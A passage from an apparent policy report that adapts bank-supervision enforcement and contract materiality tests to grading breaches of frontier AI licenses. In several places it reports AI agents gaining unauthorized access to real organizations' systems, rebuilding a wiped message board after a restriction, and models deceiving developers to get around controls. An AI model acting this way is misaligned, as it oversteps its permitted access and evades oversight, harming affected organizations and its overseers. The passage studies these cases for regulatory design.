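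Examiners list small breaches of law as "other violations". A bank must remedy one if the OCC requires it, but the OCC's examiners may not prescribe how or track whether the bank has done so. The FDIC kept a stronger check, since its examiners can issue a matter requiring attention if they return and find that a bank has not remedied a violation as directed.

Supervisors demand correction mainly through a matter requiring attention, or MRA. The examiner-in-charge sends it to the bank's board and management in a formal letter or examination report. Each MRA covers one concern and has five parts, which the OCC calls the "Five Cs": concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment.

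Suppose a bank holds a large portfolio of long-term bonds and has set no limit on how much it could lose if interest rates rise. The examiner's concern is the missing limit. The cause might be that the managers who buy the bonds also decide how much risk to take. The consequence is a loss that would reduce the bank's capital. The examiner asks for a limit and for someone independent to monitor it, without prescribing every detail. Management then commits to dates and names the people responsible, and the examiner records both.

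The text of the rule also allows an MRA for any actual violation of a banking law, whether or not it causes financial harm, but the agencies intend to limit these MRAs to "substantive" violations. A violation is substantive if it is part of a pattern or widespread in the bank, has more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, records or customers, requires more than minimal repayment to customers, or involves misconduct by insiders. A single late form would normally not qualify, but a long run of them could.

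An examiner labels an MRA "self-identified" if the bank found and disclosed the problem before the OCC found it. Examiners consider this when deciding what correction to ask for, but it does not make a substantive violation minor. That limit matters for AI because an unsecured store of model weights is just as dangerous after the developer reports it.

Examiners used to keep an MRA open after the repair to see whether it would last. The OCC's examiners must now close it once the bank has made the correction and they have confirmed that it works. If a substantially similar problem returns within three years, they label the new MRA a repeat. *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), by Jones Day, a firm that advises banks, welcomes the change because it removes a common obstacle to closing findings. The drawback is that some repairs fail only later. For example,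 a bank can show within a week that it has set a new trading limit, but it takes longer to find out whether traders respect it.

### Agreements, orders and loss of insurance

When a bank fails to correct an MRA about financial harm on time, the OCC can seek a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank's board accepts a set of corrective actions. The OCC does not normally publish the memorandum, and breaching it does not have the legal consequences of breaching an order. The OCC generally does not use one if the bank has already engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice or committed a substantive violation, because a formal order is then more suitable.

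If the main problem is capital, the OCC can instead set an individual minimum capital ratio for the bank. It can consider this when, for example, the bank's capital is below 8 percent of its total assets as measured for this purpose. The OCC first sends the bank a notice with the proposed figure, the reasons and a deadline, and the bank can respond. Staff need special approval to keep the higher minimum in place for more than 18 months, so it does not continue without review.

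The usual formal order is a cease-and-desist order. Most banks consent to one, and a bank that refuses can have a hearing. A public order must state the facts and the legal basis, and every order must contain specific requirements and deadlines. The OCC may include in an order only what is necessary to correct the problem. A federal court can enforce the order, and a breach can bring civil penalties. A willful breach is also a ground for receivership, in which the FDIC usually takes over a failed bank and winds it down. The agencies can issue a temporary order without waiting for a hearing if a bank's practice is likely to cause insolvency or other serious harm before the proceeding ends.

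The OCC can end an order when the bank has reached "substantial compliance", meaning it has met the essential requirements even if a few isolated technical ones remain unmet. It can also relax an order in part. An AI regulator that copied this standard would need to mark the essential requirements when it writes the order, or the two sides will argue later about which ones were technical.

The most severe step is terminating a bank's deposit insurance. The FDIC's board must first notify the bank's own regulator, so that the regulator can try to get the problem corrected, and then give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the board goes ahead, existing deposits stay insured for a transition period of six months to two years. This protects depositors who had no part in the breach. Businesses that depend on an AI model could need similar protection if its developer permanently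 lost its license, although a transition period would make no sense if the model itself were dangerous.

Under the new rule, failure to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC can still respond with an informal agreement, but to issue a formal order, it must show that the underlying problem meets one of the legal grounds. An AI license could avoid this gap by making timely correction a separate license condition.

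### The Wells Fargo asset cap

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The company could still take deposits and make loans within the limit.

The order required Wells Fargo to do four things before the cap could be lifted: write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve's approval, carry the plans out and pass an independent review. It set a deadline of September 30, 2018, for the first review. The Federal Reserve eased the cap temporarily in 2020 so that the bank could lend more under pandemic relief programs, and lifted it on June 3, 2025, nearly seven years after the review deadline.

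The cap put the burden of proof on Wells Fargo, because it stayed in place until the bank could show that it had fixed its controls. The bank also gave up more growth with each year of delay. The cap never shut out existing customers, which made it easier for the Federal Reserve to keep it in force.

A similar order for an AI developer could allow it to keep serving its released models while barring it from training larger ones. That would suit a developer whose testing or reporting was unreliable, but not one with poorly secured model weights, since an intruder could still steal the existing weights. A developer held at its 2018 scale would have become irrelevant long before 2025, so a cap on training could work like a revocation unless the regulator could review repairs within months.

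In 2023, the OCC wrote its own policy on such limits for banks with persistent weaknesses. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Revises Bank Enforcement Manual to Address Actions Against Banks*, the OCC could restrict growth, business activities or dividends and could require a bank to sell business lines or leave markets. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that the policy appeared in a manual appendix aimed at larger and more complex banks. The manual's August 2026 replacement has no such appendix, although the OCC can still take any action it can legally support.

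### Capital ratios as a fixed line

In one area, capital, supervisors use fixed numerical limits to decide how serious a bank's problem is. Under a system called prompt corrective action, they compare a bank's capital, the money its owners would lose before depositors did, with its assets. For most ratios they weight the assets by risk, so that a business loan counts for more than a government bond. A bank becomes undercapitalized if its common equity falls below 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its tier 1 capital below 6 percent, or its total capital below 8 percent, or if its tier 1 capital falls below 4 percent of unweighted total assets. In the same order, the limits for a significantly undercapitalized bank are 3, 4, 6 and 3 percent. A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity is 2 percent of total assets or less.

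An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth. The OCC may issue a directive to such a bank and must issue one when the bank is significantly undercapitalized. A critically undercapitalized bank must generally go into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

These lines leave little room for supervisors to delay, but reported capital can fall too late to trigger them in time. Silicon Valley Bank's ratios were well above the minimums until the week it failed in March 2023, because accounting rules kept large losses on its bonds out of the figures. A fixed line for AI would have the same problem if it depended on a number that developers calculate and that lags behind the danger. Lines based on simple facts, such as whether a required test took place, would be harder to get around.

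### The meaning of "unsafe or unsound"

Most of the ladder's upper steps depend on the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice", which Congress never defined. Courts have often used a description that John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. He described an act or omission contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that, if continued, could result in "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds.

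The test requires both imprudence and risk. A bank has not acted unsafely if it makes a careful loan and loses money, or if it breaks a sound practice without creating any risk.

Courts have disagreed about how much risk the second part requires. In 1978 a federal appeals court held in *Groos National Bank* that Congress had left regulators to develop the meaning of the phrase over time. Three years later, in *Gulf Federal*, the same court limited how far they could extend it. The Bank Board had acted against a savings association over the way it calculated interest on loans, partly because customers might lose confidence in the association. The court saw no real threat to the association's finances and warned that the Board's reasoning would lead to "open-ended supervision". Some later courts referred to practices that threaten a bank's financial integrity or create abnormal risk to its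 financial stability. Others continued to apply Horne's wording, under which possible consequences were enough.

Supervisors usually preferred the broad reading because they wanted to intervene early, while banks preferred the narrow one. The dispute rarely went to court, since banks tend to settle with an agency that will examine them again the next year.

### The 2025 proposal and where it stands

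On October 7, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to separate technical findings from material ones. Covington's *OCC and FDIC Propose Rule to Define Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2025) explains that the proposal would generally limit enforcement and matters requiring attention (MRAs) based on unsafe practices to cases of material harm to the bank's finances or material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which pays insured depositors when a bank fails.

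The OCC began to act on the idea before the rule was final. On February 27, 2026, Comptroller Jonathan Gould told bank chief executives that the agency was reviewing all outstanding MRAs that had not yet led to enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal and adopted the main definitions largely unchanged on August 27.

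An unsafe or unsound practice must still be imprudent. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Harm to financial condition means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Jones Day notes that these are all the parts of the bank's rating except management. Damage to a bank's reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances.

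The agencies set a lower threshold for a matter requiring attention (MRA) so that examiners can act earlier. The harm only has to be one that "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, which can include outcomes that are not the most likely. The agencies illustrated the difference with Silicon Valley Bank, arguing that a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable in 2022, so an examiner could have issued an MRA to a bank that such a rise would badly hurt.

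The Federal Reserve changed its own practice through a statement of principles for its supervisors instead of joining the rule. It revised the statement in April 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the statement limits MRAs and their more urgent version to problems that present a "significant probability of significant harm". It also brings back nonbinding observations. The statement is guidance, so a later board could withdraw it far more easily than a regulation. By early September, the Federal Reserve had not announced a rulemaking.

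The OCC has separately proposed to write the limit to "substantive" violations into a regulation, with comments due by October 1, but the FDIC has not joined that proposal. The three agencies follow similar principles in late 2026, but their commitments differ in strength. State supervisors, which share the oversight of state-chartered banks, have kept their own standards. They had asked the OCC and the FDIC to wait for the Federal Reserve so that similar banks would not face different rules, but the agencies declined.

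### The case for the change and the objections

Supporters of the rule argue that examiners had come to focus less on the risks that make banks fail. They say that many findings concerned policies, paperwork and committees, and that bank staff spent more and more time answering them. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that MRAs often operate as mandates in practice, and one commenter said that they had moved regulatory decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision. Some supporters also blame vague findings for pressure on banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers.

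The OCC expects to save more than $100 million a year, mostly by issuing fewer MRAs. The figure is plausible because banks can pay consultants up to $1,200 an hour to help answer them, but the agency admits that it cannot calculate the total precisely. The estimate covers only banks' costs, and a bank failure that an early finding could have prevented would quickly use up the savings.

Opponents argue that if a supervisor can issue an order only when material harm is already likely, the order may come too late to prevent it. They describe weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience, and that examiners could still use the lower MRA standard. They acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank failure, but considered this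 unlikely. No one can test either claim yet, because the rule has been in force for only about a month and banks have not gone through a period of stress under it.

The objection most relevant to AI is that the rule's test can exclude rare but severe events, because the word "likely" sets the same minimum probability whatever the size of the harm. In the earlier comparison of costs, a slightly more than 0.2 percent chance of $100 billion in damage justified a halt, yet few people would call that damage likely. A regulator that copied the test would have to let the developer carry on.

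The rule's test for the insurance fund avoids this problem because it requires only that a practice be likely to present a material *risk* of loss, which is easier to show than a likely loss. The agencies gave the example of a bank without backup sources of funding, which may be financially sound for years but is more likely to fail under stress. Drafters of an AI license could use the same wording, because storing model weights insecurely very likely creates a material risk of theft even if theft itself is unlikely.

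Commenters also worried that misconduct serious enough to ruin a small bank may hardly affect a giant one's accounts. The agencies accepted this point for individuals, for whom they kept the older test. Otherwise, they reasoned, a loan officer could behave recklessly at a large bank without consequences, then move to a small one and do the same. For banks, they answered with "tailoring", under which the threshold for material harm falls as a bank's size, complexity and other risks increase. They refused to publish size bands or a matrix showing by how much.

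At Wells Fargo, the unauthorized accounts produced only a few million dollars in fees, while the bank earned around $20 billion a year. Before the scandal became public, an examiner would have struggled to call that material harm to the bank's finances, even with a lower threshold. The examiner would have had to rely instead on the violations of consumer law, or on the risk of the fines and lawsuits that followed. Several commenters wanted harm to consumers to count directly, but the agencies said this would go beyond the legal authority for the rule.

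### Comparison with nuclear practice

The NRC's colors mostly reflect risk to the public, while the bank test depends mainly on the finances of the license holder and the insurance fund. The agencies treat a bank's effect on the wider financial system as a separate subject, and some commenters objected that a large bank can spread losses to others without suffering much itself. An AI developer could do the same if its model helped someone carry out an attack. An AI regulator could use the steps of the bank ladder, but its test would have to be harm to the public rather than the developer's financial condition.

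Bank supervisors also disclose less than the NRC. The NRC publishes the colors of most findings and each plant's place in the action matrix, withholding mainly security details. Bank supervisors keep MRAs, informal agreements and ratings confidential and generally publish only formal orders. Until August 2026 the OCC had not even published its manual on MRAs, according to the bulletin announcing the new versions (OCC 2026).

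Some of this secrecy is justified, because news of an MRA could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisor wanted to prevent. But the secrecy also means the public cannot tell whether a supervisor has ignored a problem for years. The justification would be weaker in AI, because a developer's customers could not start a bank run. It would still make sense to keep a finding about a security hole secret until the developer had closed it, after which the regulator could publish the finding.

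Both systems depend on judgment. In most nuclear cases, judgment goes into the assumptions behind a number, while bank supervisors judge directly, except where capital ratios apply. The OCC and the FDIC rejected minimum percentages for "likely", such as 10 or 51 percent, as well as dollar thresholds for "material" and any fixed period within which the harm must occur. They said a required calculation would give a "false sense of precision". Examiners must instead give the bank "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the bank can appeal.

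This approach fits AI better than the NRC's risk model does, but two examiners can grade the same facts differently. Crowell & Moring expects this to happen between agencies, where a federal examiner may record an observation and a state examiner a formal finding about the same weakness. The OCC and the FDIC have so far relied on training and examiners' judgment to separate technical findings from material ones, without detailed criteria like those the NRC introduced for minor cases in May 2026.

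## A test for when a breach of an AI license is material

An AI regulator could not copy either the NRC's risk calculation or the bank supervisors' test of financial harm, so a license would need its own definition of a material breach. Drafters could base that definition on at least five tests: the harm the breach caused, the risk it added, how much it hid from the regulator, whether it was willful, and whether it appears on a fixed list.

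### Five candidate tests

Suppose a developer leaves the server that holds its model weights open to the internet for ten days, and nobody knows whether an outsider copied them.

Actual harm should be enough to make a breach material, but a regulator should not have to prove harm. If only harm counted, this breach would not be material until someone copied the weights and misused them. Harm is the easiest ground to explain to a court, because nobody has to estimate a probability. But the grade would then depend on luck, since two developers can make the same mistake and only one may have its weights stolen. Harm can also stay hidden for months. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorized traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month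 of the Hugging Face breach. A regulator that waited for proven harm would have had little to grade in May.

A test of added risk best fits the purpose of a license. The regulator estimates how much the breach raised the chance of serious harm during the ten days, and how bad that harm would have been. It can then treat a near miss as serious. But the estimate is a guess, and the developer, which holds the access logs, benefits if it is low.

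The regulator can instead consider how much the breach reduced its own knowledge of the developer's activity. Missing access logs, for example, make an exposure of model weights worse because nobody can find out whether an outsider copied them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. Missing records are also easier to prove than added risk. However, almost every late form reduces the regulator's knowledge a little, so this test needs a threshold. It also does not cover a developer that reports everything accurately while doing something dangerous.

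Willfulness is a poor main test of whether a breach is material, because an unsecured server is equally dangerous whether someone left it open deliberately or by mistake. Proving intent also takes time, and in a large company the person who knew about the server may not be the one who decided to leave it open. Willfulness is still good evidence of what a developer will do next, and punishing it discourages others.

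A license could include a fixed list of material breaches, such as any exposure of model weights to the public internet. The regulator could then classify a breach quickly, and the developer would know the consequence in advance. But such a list treats ten seconds of exposure the same as ten days, and its drafters cannot foresee every dangerous breach. Developers may also neglect conditions that are not on the list.

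### The circumstances in contract law

Courts have long decided a similar question about contracts. When one side breaks a contract, the other can always claim damages but may stop performing only if the breach is material. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, lists five circumstances for judging whether a breach is material in section 241, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*. The New Jersey Courts list the same five criteria. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to an AI license.

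| Circumstance in section 241 | Equivalent for an AI license |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | How much of the condition's protection the public loses |
| Whether compensation can make up for the loss | Whether money could make up for the harm |
| How much the party in breach would forfeit | What a suspension would cost the developer and its users |
| How likely that party is to cure the failure, given any reasonable assurances | How likely the developer is to correct the breach, and how soon |
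| How far its behavior meets standards of good faith and fair dealing | Whether the developer acted knowingly or hid the breach |

The Restatement's official comments call the standard "necessarily imprecise and flexible" and say that these are circumstances to weigh, not rules. In one example, a builder finishes a supermarket but refuses to build a cover over a compressor because he is angry about an unrelated dispute. The owner could have another builder do it for $300, but withholds the last $40,000. The breach is not material, even though the builder acted in bad faith. This supports treating willfulness as an aggravating factor, but not treating every deliberate breach as material.

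The circumstance about forfeiture needs changing for AI, so that money a developer has already spent does not affect the grade of its breach. In contract law, a late breach is less likely to be material because the party in breach has already invested heavily in the work. A developer that breached a condition near the end of a billion-dollar training run would make the same argument. But the model is usually at its most capable by then, so the breach may be at its most dangerous.

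Contract law also has an equivalent of the fixed list, because the parties can make an event an express condition, and then even a small failure releases the other side. In another example from the Restatement, a charterer agrees to pay freight on condition that a ship reaches New York ready for loading by March 1. If the ship is ready on March 2, the charterer owes nothing. The parties have to make the condition clear, though, and a stock phrase such as "time is of the essence" does not necessarily do so. Declaring all of a license's conditions material would be a stock phrase of the same kind, so naming a few specific breaches would be better.

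In contract law, a material failure by one side normally suspends the other side's duties first, and ends them only if the failure remains uncured for too long. Licensing could make the same distinction between suspension and revocation.

In the contract case *Walker & Co. v. Harrison*, the court warned that deciding that the other party has committed a material breach is "fraught with peril", because a party that stops performing is itself in breach if a court later disagrees. A regulator would not owe contract damages for a mistaken suspension, but a court could cancel the order, and the regulator might then hesitate to suspend in the next case. Written reasons under each heading of the test would help the regulator defend the order.

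### The Supreme Court's account in *Escobar*

In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, for counseling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from people who defraud it. The Supreme Court held that the clinic's bills could be false under the Act, but only if the clinic had broken a requirement that was material to the government's decision to pay.

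In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that liability does not depend on whether the government had expressly called a requirement a condition of payment (SCOTUSblog). The government had argued that any violation was material if the defendant knew it would entitle the government to refuse payment. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected this view and called the materiality standard "demanding", according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2016). The reason is partly practical. Programs such as Medicare are so complex that almost anyone who submits a claim will violate some technical rule, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. A frontier AI license with dozens of conditions could create the same problem.

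Two of the passages quoted in Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court's Decision in Escobar* are useful to drafters. Under the first, minor or insubstantial noncompliance is not material. Under the second, if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

The National Law Review summarizes the test as whether the agency would have paid the claim had it known of the violation. For an AI license, the question would be whether the regulator, had it known the facts, would have granted the license or allowed the next stage of work on the same terms. The NRC grades misleading information in a similar way. The loss-of-knowledge test needs this threshold so that a late report that would not have changed the regulator's decision counts as a technical breach.

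A new AI regulator would have few past decisions to use as evidence of what it would have done. Also, if it let ten developers deploy models with overdue evaluations, the eleventh could argue that the deadline was never material. The regulator could protect itself by recording, each time it chose correction, why correction was enough in that case.

The False Claims Act's demanding standard may also be too strict to borrow in full for suspensions. The Act punishes past conduct with triple damages, so a high bar keeps people from being ruined over technicalities. A suspension is mainly meant to prevent future harm, and too high a bar would leave a danger in place. A drafter could require a demanding showing of materiality for heavy penalties and a lesser one for interim restrictions.

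### Wording in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses the word "material" in several places but does not define it. Each year, a large developer's auditor would have to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework and describe any "material deviations". The closest the bill comes to a definition is for a "material modification" to the framework, which is a significant change, including one to how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. By analogy, a deviation would be material if it significantly changed how the developer controls that risk in practice.

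Under the bill, a civil penalty would be available for any violation of the framework duties, whether or not the deviation was material, so the auditor's finding would not decide the sanction. A license would have to specify the consequence of each grade of deviation.

The most useful wording is for auditors, whose licenses the Commerce Department would have to revoke if they departed from their approved plans in a way that "materially impairs" their ability to fulfill their responsibilities. The drafter of a developer's license could adapt this by asking whether a breach materially impairs the protection that the condition is meant to provide.

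The bill also has a fixed list of critical safety incidents that developers must report:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside tests designed to provoke it, if this materially increases catastrophic risk

An incident should count as a material breach only if a failure to meet a license condition contributed to it, because a determined intelligence service might steal weights from a developer that met every security condition. A developer can also break a condition without any incident following, so a drafter should not simply turn a list of incidents into a list of material breaches.

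### A combined definition

None of the five tests works alone, but a drafter can combine them. Under the following definition, which is an application of the sources above and not existing law, a breach is material if any of these is true:

- It substantially weakens protection against catastrophic harm.
- It deprives the regulator of information that would probably have changed a decision about the license.
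- It contributed to serious harm.
- The license names it in advance as material.

The list in the license should be short. It could include knowingly giving the regulator false information. For breaches not on the list, willfulness would raise the grade of a borderline breach and increase the penalty.

Classifying a breach as material does not determine the sanction. For example, a false report about a retired model could be material and deserve a heavy fine, even though suspending the license would protect nobody.

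### Why AI has no core damage frequency

The first part of the definition depends on risk. The NRC can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the frequency of core damage, but nobody has an accepted way to estimate how much a failed AI safeguard adds to the risk of harm.

Reactor models estimate how often an agreed outcome, serious damage to the fuel, would occur. The feared outcomes from AI include a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer's control, and each could happen in many ways. Engineers can also use long records of similar pumps and valves to estimate how often a reactor's will fail. Frontier models have no comparable record, and developers replace them within months.

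The causes of failure differ too. Unlike a pump, a capable model might look for ways around a safety system, as a thief does. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a warning from a United Nations scientific panel that current safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand and plan around them. If so, a safeguard's past success rate is weak evidence that it will work on the next model.

To grade a breach, a regulator needs to know how much one missing safeguard adds to the risk. An estimate for the whole industry over ten years cannot show that, even if it is right. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten percent.

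### Factors a regulator can grade

A regulator can still grade facts that affect the risk. The levels in this table are a suggestion.

| Factor | Less serious | Serious | Most serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lost | Several independent safeguards still worked | One still worked | None worked, and only luck prevented harm |
| Duration | Hours | Days or weeks | Months, or nobody can tell |
| Capability of the model | Recent tests found no dangerous capability | Tests are out of date or unclear | Tests found a dangerous capability, or nobody tested |
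| Reversibility | The developer can undo all effects | It can undo some, or only slowly | It cannot undo them |

Safeguards lost and duration mainly indicate how likely harm is, while capability and reversibility indicate how bad it could be. Reversibility also matters because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if someone can stop it beforehand. A developer can withdraw a model it serves from its own computers but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. A breach that could lead to the release of weights therefore calls for action before the release.

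The regulator should not add the four grades into a single score, because a short duration could then offset a missing safeguard. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a way to avoid such trade-offs. A regulator would score each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. It would refuse approval if any score fell below its threshold, or could approve the use with conditions such as a mandatory human veto. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's uncertainty range would also have to meet the threshold, so weak evidence would count against the developer.

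This is one author's proposal, not an accepted standard, and the scores would be no easier to measure than the probability of harm. The separate thresholds are still worth adopting. For example, a regulator could presume a breach material if the model's capability is at least "serious" and either safeguards or reversibility is at the most serious level.

The server left open for ten days would meet that standard if tests had found a dangerous capability and no other safeguard protected the weights. The presumption would not apply if the weights were encrypted and the key was stored elsewhere, because the encryption would still have protected them and an outsider would have copied only unusable data.

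### A break-even rule for suspension

After finding a material breach, the regulator must decide whether the developer may keep working while it corrects the problem. The earlier cost comparison used the probability of harm over the whole correction period, but a daily version is easier to apply.

Let *p* now be the probability that the breach leads to serious harm on any one day, and *C* the cost to the public of a day's suspension, while *H* is still the size of the harm. Suppose correction takes *T* days and a suspension would remove the added risk. The exact chance of harm during that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ, which is very close to *p* × *T* when that product is small. The two costs are then:

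Letting the work continue: *p* × *T* × *H*

Suspending it: *C* × *T*

Suspension is worth it when the first cost is greater than the second. Both contain *T*, so it cancels out:

***p* × *H* > *C***

The length of the correction period affects how much is at stake, but not whether suspension is the better choice, because a shorter period reduces both the risk of continuing and the burden of a halt. A breach dangerous enough to justify a thirty-day halt therefore also justifies a three-day one. This holds even though a developer may argue, as the operator could at Davis-Besse, that it needs only a few more days and that the risk over so short a time is tiny.

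*C* is the loss to the public, not the developer's lost revenue. If customers can switch to another company's model, the public loses much less than the developer does. Halting a training run usually harms users little at first, while withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses rely on can harm them a lot.

With assumed figures of $100 billion for *H* and $10 million a day for *C*, the break-even point is:

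*p* = $10 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a day

Over a 20-day halt, this daily probability adds up to the 0.2 percent in the earlier example. If the order instead took a widely used product offline at a cost of $200 million a day, *p* would have to exceed 1 in 500 a day. The choice of what to suspend can therefore matter as much as the estimate of risk.

The length of the correction period matters again if stopping and restarting has a fixed cost, such as lost progress in a training run. If that cost is $100 million and *p* is 1 in 2,000 a day, the expected harm is $50 million a day, which is $40 million more than the daily cost of a halt. A halt is then worthwhile only if correction would take more than two and a half days. The simple rule also assumes that *p* stays constant. If the location of an open server has just become public, most of the danger may come in the first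 hours, and a halt that begins a week later may achieve little.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar test, which treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because that test applies to the model as a whole, a very useful model could pass even with an unsecured server that the developer could fix in a day. To judge a breach, the regulator should compare only the risk that the breach adds with the cost of removing that risk.

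### Uncertainty and interim restrictions

Suppose the regulator's best guess for *p* is 1 in 20,000 a day, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. As an interim restriction, the developer could move the weights to an isolated network, which costs $0.5 million a day and removes 90 percent of the added risk. The table shows the expected daily cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, with the same assumed values of *H* and *C*.

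| Daily probability *p* | Continue without limits | Interim restriction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 1 in 20,000 (best guess) | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 200 | 500 | 50.5 | 10 |

Without the restriction, suspension is the worse choice on the best guess, because continuing costs $5 million a day and suspending costs $10 million. If the true cost of continuing is ten times higher, suspension is clearly right. A regulator that thinks the first three rows equally likely should average them, which gives an expected cost of $18.5 million a day for continuing and makes suspension the better choice. The high estimate raises the average so much because continuing costs $45 million a day more than the best guess if that guess is ten times too low, but only $4.5 million less if it is ten times too high. Even if the high and low figures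 have only one chance in eight each, the average is just high enough to justify suspension.

Averaging the estimates gives developers a reason to reduce the uncertainty. If a developer's logs show that nobody reached the server, the regulator can take most of the weight off the high estimate, but it has no reason to do so if the developer kept no logs. However, a nervous official can justify almost any halt by adding an alarming estimate to the table. The regulator should therefore publish the range of estimates it used and its reasons for the highest one, once doing so would no longer expose a security hole.

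The restriction changes the best choice more than a better estimate of *p* would. It costs less than suspension in each of the first three rows, and continuing without limits is only slightly cheaper than the restriction in the first. Suspension is the best choice only when the tenth of the risk that remains under the restriction costs more than the extra $9.5 million a day for a full halt, which happens when *p* is above about 1 in 1,050 a day, roughly ten times the earlier threshold. The restriction is the best choice when *p* is between about 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 1,050 a day, so a regulator whose estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction will often still choose correctly.

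The result depends on the restriction working. If it removed only half of the added risk, suspension would be better when that added risk was above roughly 1 in 5,300 a day. The regulator should therefore verify a restriction before relying on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI rebuilt a service that its agents had been misusing and wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting.

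The FRONTIER Act would allow an order of this kind in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could restrict just part of a model's development or use, and make the restriction apply only when specified safeguards are absent. A license could allow the same kind of order for ordinary material breaches.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares only future costs, so it does nothing to deter breaches. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a required test and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. The sanction has to exceed $20 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. Yet if the test would have found nothing, *p* × *H* is below *C* and the rule gives no reason to suspend. Deterrence therefore has to come from penalties. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for each violation, a single violation would have to last more than 20 days for the penalty to exceed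 $20 million.

The rule also favors large developers. The more people depend on a developer's model, the higher *C* becomes and the more risk the developer can impose before suspension is worth it. A regulator can limit this advantage by requiring developers to plan for a halt, for example by keeping an older model ready for users.

Trust affects the calculation only indirectly, through the regulator's estimate of *p*, which relies on information from the developer. A developer that lied about one test may have lied about others, so after a proven deception the regulator should widen its range for every condition it has not checked itself. The public's confidence in the license also matters, but the formula has no term for it.

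*H* is the hardest value to set, because some losses cannot be compensated. If a death counts as $10 million, an attack that kills 50 people counts as $500 million. With *C* at $10 million a day, the rule would then justify suspension only if *p* exceeded 2 percent a day. If *p* were 1 percent, a regulator following the rule would let the work continue through a 30-day correction period, with about a 26 percent chance that 50 people die. Few people would accept that result, particularly since the people at risk may gain nothing from the model and never agreed to the danger.

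At the other extreme, if *H* includes everyone's death, it could be so large that any probability above zero justifies a halt, and the rule would no longer distinguish between breaches. The rule therefore makes sense only for harms that people can repair or pay for. For deaths and other irreversible harms, the license could set a maximum tolerable probability that does not depend on *C*, and require a halt or a verified restriction whenever the regulator cannot rule out that a breach exceeds it.

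## Grading breaches of security, evaluation, deployment and reporting conditions

The definition of a material breach is the same for all four kinds of license condition, but the facts that decide the grade differ. The same delay can be harmless under one condition and dangerous under another. If a security review is a week late, the regulator needs to know whether an outsider could have reached the model weights during that week. If an incident report is a week late, the regulator needs to know who would have acted on it.

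As an exercise, this section applies the definition in the previous section to both real and invented cases. The real ones come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none of which held a license. Grading a case as "material" here does not mean that a company broke a law.

### Security conditions

Suppose a license requires a developer to review every three months who has access to its model weights. One review is nine days late, but it finds that everyone with access should have it. This is a technical breach, because a review on time would not have removed anyone's access or changed what the regulator did.

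Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights onto an unencrypted laptop to work from home, and a thief steals the laptop. Earlier tests had found that the model could help carry out serious cyberattacks. The breach is material on the day of the theft, even if the thief only wants to sell the laptop, because no safeguard is left and the developer cannot get the copy back.

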